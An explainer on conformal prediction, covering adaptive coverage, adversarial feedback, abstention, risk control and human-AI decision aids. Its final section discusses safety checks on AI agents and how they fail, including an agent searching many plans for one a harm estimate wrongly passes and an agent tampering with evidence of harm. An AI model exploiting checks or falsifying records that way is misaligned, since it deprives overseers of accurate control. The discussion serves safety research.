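Here err_t is 1 if the set for case t missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. The threshold for case t is set so that a share 1 − α_t of the calibration scores fall at or below it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The proof of long-run coverage takes three steps.

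1. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so the next case is a hit and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and α_t falls. No step is larger than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
3. Rearranging this shows that the miss rate differs from α by exactly |α₁ − α_{T+1}|/(γT). Since α_{T+1} can't leave its range, the difference is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

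The proof uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence of patients, including one chosen by a rival who knows the method. If the clinic starts at α₁ = 0.1, the bound is (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005, the bound is about 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000.

The bound of 0.18 is larger than the target of 0.1 mainly because it also covers miss rates below the target. The miss rate exceeds the target only if α_t has fallen, and α_t can fall by at most 0.1 + γ. The excess is therefore at most 0.105/(γT), which is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.21 points after 10,000.

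A larger step size tightens the bound and lets the method adapt faster, but makes the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row make the next set contain every condition, compared with 23 misses when γ = 0.005. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast the data change, which the user doesn't know in advance. In later work they ran several step sizes in parallel and combined the results.

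In tests on the daily volatility of share prices, coverage with a fixed level moved far from 90 percent over long periods for four of the twelve shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over any two-year period varied no more than the success rate of independent coin flips with a 90 percent chance of success. In a test on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, with counties ordered by time zone, coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply when results from a new time zone began to arrive. Coverage with the adaptive level stayed close to 90 percent.

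Coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the plain error in predicted volatility as the score, instead of dividing that error by the prediction, because the size of the plain error changed more over time.

### Full sets and empty sets

Suppose the clinic ignores the photographs. It lists all 40 conditions for nine patients, gives the tenth an empty set, and repeats the pattern. Exactly 90 percent of the sets contain the true condition, whatever the rival does, but the doctor learns nothing about any patient from them. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses an example of this kind to show that long-run coverage alone is too weak a requirement.

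Adaptive conformal inference can behave similarly. Bastani and colleagues tested it on 5,283 cases in which the true answer's score rose steadily from 0 to 0.5. Every score was higher than all the earlier ones, so standard split conformal prediction would have missed every time. The adaptive method kept its long-run coverage, but mostly by returning the widest possible interval, which had a width of 2. Occasionally it returned a narrower interval, which missed the true answer, and then it went back to the widest. The average width was 1.84, whereas intervals just wide enough to contain every answer would have averaged 0.5.

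### Coverage within groups and thresholds

Bastani and colleagues therefore set a stricter target for their method, MVP, which aims for 90 percent coverage among cases that received a similar threshold. The clinic's pattern misses this target because coverage is 100 percent among the full sets and zero among the empty ones. MVP also aims for 90 percent coverage within each group the user names in advance, such as patients with old phones. These groups may overlap.

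The method divides the possible thresholds into ranges, 40 in most of the experiments. For each range and group, it records how far coverage has been above or below the target. When a new patient arrives, it combines the records for that patient's groups and looks for two neighbouring ranges, one with too much coverage so far and one with too little. It then chooses at random between two almost identical thresholds on either side of the boundary between these ranges. Because the thresholds are so close, both would give a hit or both would give a miss. That result improves the record if the chosen threshold is in one range and worsens it if the threshold is in the other. The method sets the odds of the random choice to balance these two effects, as in the weather forecaster example.

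This fails if the opponent can place the true answer's score in the tiny gap between the two thresholds. Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that no very small interval of scores has a large probability, which a developer can ensure by adding a little noise to the scores. For a group and range with n cases, the coverage error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The bound on this error also grows with the number of groups and ranges, so a clinic that names many groups may need a lot of data before the guarantee is useful.

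On the rising scores, MVP's intervals had an average width of 0.53. In another test, Bastani and colleagues added different amounts of noise to share prices on every second day, every third day and so on, up to every twentieth day. Adaptive conformal inference kept its overall coverage close to the 90 percent target but fell well short of it in most of these groups of days, while MVP came close in all of them. On ordinary data, MVP's extra protection made its sets only slightly larger. Its ImageNet sets averaged 2.14 answers, compared with 2.05 for a standard conformal method, and both methods had about 90 percent coverage.

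### Regret and coverage at each moment

Limiting regret is another way to rule out useless sets. In online learning, regret usually means how much more loss a method incurs than the best fixed choice in hindsight. For prediction sets, the fixed choice is a single threshold, and the loss is often the quantile regression loss.

The best fixed threshold can be a poor standard for judging a method when conditions change. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 crossings by day and then 1,000 at night. The best single threshold in hindsight is 1.6 metres, the same as the weighted threshold for equal numbers of day and night images, so it covers only 80 percent of cases at night. A method could match this standard and still give the operator too little coverage at night.

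*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) defines regret differently. At each step, it measures how far the probability that the next set will contain the true answer, given the past, is from 90 percent. The regret is the expected sum of these distances. For the clinic's full and empty sets, the distance is 10 percentage points nine times out of ten and 90 points once, so it averages 18 points even though long-run coverage is exactly 90 percent.

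Their method uses the scores from one period to set the threshold for the next, and each period is three times as long as the one before. After every case it checks all the recent stretches of the current period. If a stretch contains n cases, the method calculates

|hits − 0.9n| / √n

and starts again with short periods if this exceeds a chosen limit. In their experiments the limit was 4. If coverage fell to zero, the method would notice after about 20 cases. A fall to 60 percent would take about 180 cases, and a fall to 87 percent nearly 18,000.

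If the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times in T cases, the average coverage error is at most about √((N+1)/T), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For three changes in 10,000 cases, this expression equals 0.02, or two percentage points. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can beat this rate in the worst case. They also prove similar upper and lower bounds for gradual drift.

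The proof uses a much higher limit than the experiments did. For a period that begins at the thousandth case, the proof's limit is about 69, while even 1,000 misses in a row would give only 28. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how the method performs in practice. They covered four settings with 10,000 cases each. The best step size for adaptive conformal inference varied across settings, and the new method did about as well as the best step size in each.

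This stronger guarantee assumes a more limited adversary, who can change the distribution of cases at any time but must keep the cases independent of one another. That assumption is suitable for new cameras or a seasonal disease, but not for an adversary who chooses the next patient after seeing which earlier prediction sets missed the true outcome.

### Coverage and set size as a game

Prediction sets cannot be useful against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose the adversary sees each set in advance and can choose any outcome. It will choose an outcome outside the set whenever there is one, so only sets that list every possible outcome will contain the true one. Any method with 90 percent coverage must therefore return the full list at least 90 percent of the time.

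Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, cite a formal result of this kind by Srinivas and look for a method whose set sizes depend on how hostile the data are. They describe numerical prediction as a repeated game in which a player chooses an interval and an opponent chooses the answer. With 99 calibration scores, the player has only 101 intervals to choose from, one for each miscoverage level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The opponent's answer matters only through the lowest level at which the interval would miss it. The results of each round are whether the interval missed the answer and how long the interval was.

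In 1956 David Blackwell showed when a player can force the average of several such results towards a target, whatever the opponent does. For a convex target, the player needs a good reply to every way the opponent might randomize. If the opponent's levels are all equally likely, as they are for exchangeable data, a player who chooses the level 0.1 misses in 10 percent of rounds. If the opponent always picks answers that only the widest interval contains, the player has to use that interval about 90 percent of the time to get the same miss rate.

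The player doesn't know in advance how the opponent will behave, so Principato and Stoltz use a strategy that makes calibrated forecasts of the opponent's next move and responds to them. This strategy keeps long-run coverage close to the target against any opponent. The intervals can be shorter if the opponent plays in only some of the possible ways, and for exchangeable data their length approaches what is appropriate for such data. The user has to know an upper limit on the prediction error, because otherwise the widest interval would be infinitely long.

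### Late, missing and false diagnoses

Gibbs and Candès assume that the true answer arrives before the next case, and they list delayed answers as an open problem. Suppose the clinic learns each diagnosis 100 patients late. When α_t falls below 0, the sets become full, but up to 100 earlier misses may still be unreported. With γ = 0.005, Gibbs and Candès's summing argument gives a maximum of about 111 misses above the permitted 10 percent, compared with 21 when there is no delay. That excess is at most about 11 percentage points after 1,000 patients and about one point after 10,000.

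Sometimes the clinic learns that a set missed but not what the true answer was. For example, the doctor may try the treatment for every condition in the set and find that none works. Adaptive conformal inference and MVP still work in this case, because their updates depend only on whether the set missed. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method designed for it, which chooses at random from a fixed list of thresholds and favours those that have done well. When the set contains the true answer, the method can calculate how every threshold on the list would have done, but a miss reveals only that every stricter threshold would also have missed.

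On ImageNet with a target miss rate of 10 percent, the method missed 13.1 percent of the time over 50,000 cases, and 15.6 percent when the scores changed during the test. With 70,000 cases, the 13.1 percent rate fell to 11.6 percent, but the average set grew from 47 to 55 of the 1,000 classes. The published bound on the excess miss rate doesn't limit it, because one of the bound's terms contains that same rate. The method's loss function does imply a limit. At α = 0.1, it gives a miss a loss of 0.91 and a hit a loss of 0.19, plus a term for set size that shrinks as the planned number of cases grows. Always returning every class gives a loss of about 0.19, so a method with vanishing regret must eventually almost never miss, which it achieves by pushing its sets towards the full list of classes.

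The problem is worse if the clinic doesn't hear about some of its misses. Suppose it learns of every hit but only half of the misses, because some patients with an overlooked melanoma never return. Adaptive conformal inference keeps misses at 10 percent of the known cases, so the true miss rate is about 18 percent. If the clinic hears of no misses, α_t rises after every reported hit and the sets keep shrinking. The clinic can avoid this by confirming the diagnosis for a randomly chosen tenth of its patients and updating only on those. It then needs ten times as many patients to reach the same bound.

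An adversary who falsifies diagnoses can shift the miss rate. If they disguise misses as hits for 5 percent of patients, the reported miss rate still approaches 10 percent, but the true rate can reach 15 percent. If they report false misses for 10 percent of patients, these use up the whole 10 percent allowance, and the prediction sets have to include almost every possible diagnosis to prevent any real misses.

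### Misses at the worst time

An attacker who is willing to wait can exploit adaptive conformal inference even when every diagnosis is correct and on time. Suppose the rival first refers 800 easy patients. The clinic's sets contain the correct diagnosis for all of them, so α_t rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the sets shrink. The rival then refers only difficult patients, and the sets can miss the correct diagnosis 112 times in a row before they expand to include every possible diagnosis. The miss rate over all 912 patients is 12.3 percent, which is within the bound, even though the sets were wrong for every difficult patient.

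The clinic can limit such runs by capping α_t at 0.1. The summing argument then applies from any starting point, so no stretch of cases can contain more than 21 misses above the permitted 10 percent. But the sets stay larger than necessary when the patients are easy.

A cap doesn't help if a few cases matter much more than the rest. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 crossings and its sets miss an obstacle at ten of them, a miss rate of 1 percent. Ten of the crossings have people nearby, and a miss at one of those causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 100. If the misses fall at random, the expected total loss is about 2,000, the same as from stopping every time. If an attacker makes all ten misses happen near people, the total is 100,000, with the same coverage.

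Treating those crossings as a separate group gives little protection, because the guarantee depends on long-run averages and ten cases are far too few. The operator could calibrate the decisions directly, counting losses rather than misses, but that would also need more than ten cases to learn from. It is safer to stop at those crossings regardless of what the prediction set contains.

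## Acting on uncertainty by abstaining, asking for help or informing people

An operator can take a decision away from the model by making the robot stop at dangerous crossings, whatever its prediction set contains. Abstention takes decisions away case by case, because the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and a person handles the rest.

### Answering only above a threshold

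Suppose the skin clinic tests its model on 1,000 photographs with known diagnoses. The model is wrong on 4 of the 400 photographs where its confidence is at least 95 percent, 21 of the 300 where it is between 80 and 95 percent, 50 of the 200 where it is between 60 and 80 percent, and 55 of the 100 where it is below 60 percent. Each wrong answer causes a loss of 10, and each specialist review of a photograph causes a loss of 1.

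| Lowest confidence accepted | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 13.0% | 1,300 |
| 60% | 90% | 8.3% | 850 |
| 80% | 70% | 3.6% | 550 |
| 95% | 40% | 1.0% | 640 |

A review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 10 percent. A quarter of the answers between 60 and 80 percent confidence are wrong, so the specialist should review those as well as the answers below 60 percent. With a threshold of 60 percent, only 8.3 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, but that average includes more confident answers, which are wrong less often.

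The trade-off also depends on how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. If the ranking were no better than chance, the error rate among accepted answers would stay at 13 percent at every threshold, and raising the threshold would only increase the number of reviews. The table stops being valid if the patient population changes, and an attacker who reverses the ranking can make the error rate among accepted answers higher than it would be with no filter.

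A robustness certificate, which proves that no change within a chosen distance can alter the answer, can replace the confidence threshold. But certified answers can still be wrong. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, 70.1 percent of the photographs passed the full certificate and only 56.1 percent were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five accepted answers was wrong.

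### Conformal risk control

The clinic can also start from the loss it is willing to accept and let the calibration data determine the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for any system with a setting λ that makes it more cautious. The loss must have a known maximum B and must never rise as λ rises. If R(λ) is the average loss on n calibration examples, the method uses the smallest λ for which

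(n × R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, provided the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or below α.

For the clinic, λ is the confidence threshold, and the loss is 1 if the model gives a wrong answer and 0 if it is right or abstains. With α = 0.03, a threshold of 60 percent fails because (75 + 1)/1,001 is 7.6 percent. A threshold of 80 percent passes because (25 + 1)/1,001 is 2.6 percent. The 3 percent limit applies to all patients, including those for whom the model abstains. If the model answers for 70 percent of patients and 3 percent of all patients get a wrong answer, 4.3 percent of its answers are wrong.

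The B in the formula is the new case's loss, which is unknown and so is set to the worst possible value. If someone knew all n + 1 losses, they could choose the smallest setting at which the average loss was at most α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The clinic's setting is at least as cautious, so the new case's expected loss can't be higher there.

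Split conformal prediction is the special case in which a miss has a loss of 1. Other losses can depend on the size of the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a model that marks the pixels of a polyp in images of the gut, and defined the loss as the share of the polyp it missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10 percent on the average loss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An average of 10 percent could mean that the model misses a tenth of every polyp or all of one polyp in ten. A doctor who cares about the difference has to choose a loss that reflects it.

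The guarantee fails if more caution can increase the loss. A robot that slows down near people is usually safer, but one that stops in the middle of a road may cause a crash. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, B, whatever limit the user chose. Replacing each loss with the highest loss at any more cautious setting restores the guarantee, but the chosen setting may then be far too cautious.

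Recent work looks for less drastic solutions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case has little effect on the result. Losses that never rise with more caution ensure stability, but methods that are stable for other reasons can have a similar guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies risk control to how often a system takes each action, where more caution doesn't always reduce the expected loss either.

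The polyp test used random splits of one pool of images, so it didn't cover distribution shift or attacks. To account for small changes to the input, a developer can calibrate on the worst loss that any permitted change could cause.

### Robots that ask a person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses the size of a prediction set to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. A language model writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and split conformal prediction keeps the options above a threshold as the prediction set. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose, and the person stops the robot when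 none of them is right.

If people always answer correctly, a plan fails only when the set leaves out the right action, so with 85 percent coverage, at least 85 percent of plans are correct. The researchers calibrated on 400 scenarios and used a stricter target so the guarantee would hold for 99 percent of calibration sets.

Multi-step tasks are harder because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues score a task by the lowest probability the model assigns to the correct action at any step. If the correct action passes the threshold at that step, it passes at all the others, so one threshold works for the entire task.

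The table shows results from tests with real robots. The simple method adds up the model's raw probabilities until they reach a total that the researchers adjusted to give about the same share of correct plans.

| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | Conformal sets | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, 75% | Simple method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
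| Sorting food, 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | Conformal sets | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | Simple method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The guarantee covers the plans but not their execution, so a robot can still drop the bowl. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85 percent target, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, 87 percent of the plans were still correct, but the system needed help in 86 percent of cases.

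Failures may also be concentrated in the cases where the system acts without help. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33 percent of trials, and 13 percent of all plans were wrong. A guarantee on the average error rate allows every wrong plan to come from the trials without help, in which case 39 percent of the robot's unaided decisions would have been wrong.

Ren and colleagues assumed that people give correct help. If a person chose wrongly in one of ten requests for help, the share of correct plans in the kitchen could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. The test scenarios also came from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, so the experiments didn't test a distribution shift or an attack. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the only action in the set might be wrong, and the robot would carry it out without asking.

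### Adjusting the decision directly

*Conformal Decision Theory* drops the prediction set and adjusts how boldly the system acts. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates its setting:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

Here a higher λ means bolder decisions, ε is the target for the average loss, and η is the step size. A loss above the target makes the next decision more cautious. The same summing argument as for adaptive conformal inference shows that the average loss after t decisions is at most

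ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The bound requires a safe setting, λ_safe, low enough that if the system stays at or below it for K decisions, its average loss over them is no higher than the target. With λ₁ = 0.5, λ_safe = 0, η = 0.05 and K = 10, the average loss after 1,000 decisions is at most two percentage points above the target.

Including every possible answer always makes a prediction set safe, but a robot may have no action that is always safe. In the paper's simulations, pedestrians sometimes walked into a robot that was standing still.

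These simulations used a recorded video of a busy crossing. The robot had to reach a goal while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The researchers compared their controller with a planner that avoided prediction sets from adaptive conformal inference.

| Planner | Time to goal (seconds) | Average distance (metres) | Closest distance (metres) | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
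| Ignores people | 8.6 | 4.1 | 0.16 | yes |
| Avoids prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 | 4.6–5.2 | 0.08–0.80 | yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 50 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 0.61 | yes |
| Conformal controller, step sizes 100–1,000 | 16.2–17.4 | 3.6–4.0 | 1.12–1.27 | no |
| Always very cautious | never arrived | 6.3 | 2.27 | no |

The controller was faster because it ignored errors that didn't affect the robot. A wrong forecast about a distant pedestrian enlarged the prediction sets and could block the robot's path, but didn't change the controller's loss. At a step size of 50, however, the robot hit someone even though it kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above the target average.

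The bound holds for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as the system observes its true losses. The pedestrian test was much narrower, because it used one video and the people in it couldn't react to the robot. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) extends the method to several agents, with the same kind of bound and the same need for a safe setting.

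### Prediction sets in human hands

The kitchen robot's guarantee assumes that a person can pick the right answer from a set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this by giving 450 people one of three tasks: recognizing objects in briefly shown photographs, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. In each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage.

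In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for people given three answers. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and they helped most when they contained a single answer. When the researchers increased the average size of the conformal sets for the emotion task from 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent.

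The sets helped people use the model, but the model alone was more accurate than the aided people on two of the three tasks. It answered 67.2 percent of the emotion questions correctly, and it was also more accurate at classifying names. The aided people were more accurate only at recognizing objects.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked whether people should be free to choose an answer outside a classifier's prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. At every competitive level of coverage, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could go outside it. Unaided people were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8 percent of the time.

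People who must choose from the set depend more on its coverage. If a distribution shift lowered coverage to 70 percent and none of the sets were empty, their average accuracy could be at most 70 percent, which is lower than people achieved unaided. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez didn't test this and leave distribution shift to future work. A clinic that can't check the sets' coverage therefore has a good reason to let doctors overrule them, even though allowing this lowered accuracy under normal conditions.

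*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people label images with a model's help, including when the images are distorted. Each of 600 people labelled four ordinary images and twelve heavily distorted ones, choosing from a very large number of labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95 percent coverage target. People with conformal sets were as accurate as those with the other displays, or less accurate, on ordinary images, but did slightly better on distorted ones.

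Set size probably explains some of this. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, reports that the sets for ordinary images averaged about 11 labels when the image was easy and 30 when it was hard. For distorted images, the averages were about 17 and 61. Some people thought of a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their options.

The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the stated coverage is wrong. For the distorted images that people saw, the sets still contained the correct label 95 percent of the time, while the top ten answers contained it only 83 percent of the time. Hullman writes that the team would ideally have included cases where the guarantee was false. None of these three studies had an attacker choose or alter the images.

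Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance to 272 participants. Stating the system's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but describing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong. This supports giving the skin doctor separate coverage figures for patients with old phones.

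*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules for sending each case to a person or a model. On one dataset of 717 items, unaided people were right 46.1 percent of the time, and people who saw suggestions from the model Sonnet were right 50.2 percent. Sonnet alone reached 53.4 percent, and no rule for combining it with people did better. An ideal rule would have reached 70.4 percent because people and the model often made different mistakes, but the tested rules didn't reliably pick the one that was right.

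Hullman and colleagues argue that automation should give the best decisions when the person knows nothing the model doesn't. Doctors often know things the model doesn't, but participants in the experiments with images and short texts had no comparable information. Those results may therefore understate what experts could add.

### Blocking actions that may cause harm

The people in these experiments saw every case, but an AI system that takes thousands of actions an hour would need an automatic check. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm and blocking the action if the bound is too high.

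Several theories about the world may fit the data but imply different levels of danger. Suppose three theories describe what happens if the delivery robot proceeds at a crossing. A theory's plausibility is its posterior probability, which combines its prior probability with how well it predicted past data.

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
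| B | 8% | 5% | 0.0040 |
| C | 2% | 50% | 0.0100 |

The products add up to an average probability of harm of 1.5 percent, so a robot that stops at 2 percent would proceed. Bengio and colleagues instead take the theory with the largest product and use its probability of harm as the bound. Theory C has the largest product here, so the bound is 50 percent and the robot stops.

With enough data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm, because the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible one. A less plausible theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

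This proof assumes that the true theory is on a list of distinct theories and has a prior probability above zero. It also assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, although the paper derives other bounds for data that aren't independent. If the true theory isn't on the list, the data favour the theory closest to it overall. That theory could still be badly wrong about rare accidents, because they make up so little of the data.

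Even when the true theory is on the list, nobody knows how much data is enough for the bound to hold. Suppose further observations change the plausibilities to 98.9 percent for A, 1 percent for B and 0.1 percent for C. Theory A now has the largest product, so the bound falls to 0.1 percent and the robot proceeds. If C is true, the bound is 500 times too low, and the robot loses 50 on average, compared with 2 if it had stopped. If the bound is too high, the system blocks useful actions.

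A correct bound on each action's chance of harm doesn't limit the total harm. A system that allows actions with up to a 0.01 percent chance of harm could cause an average of ten harmful events per 100,000 actions.

An estimate that is right on average may also fail to control an agent that searches for plans. Suppose the estimate is far too low for one possible plan in a thousand. An agent that searches 10,000 plans for one that passes the check will have about ten such errors to exploit. The check therefore needs a bound that holds for the action the agent proposes, which is much harder to guarantee than average accuracy.

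Bengio and colleagues describe another danger, in which an agent tampers with the evidence so that the records show no harm when harm has occurred. They leave collecting reliable data about harm to future work and list inaccurate probability estimates among the open problems.
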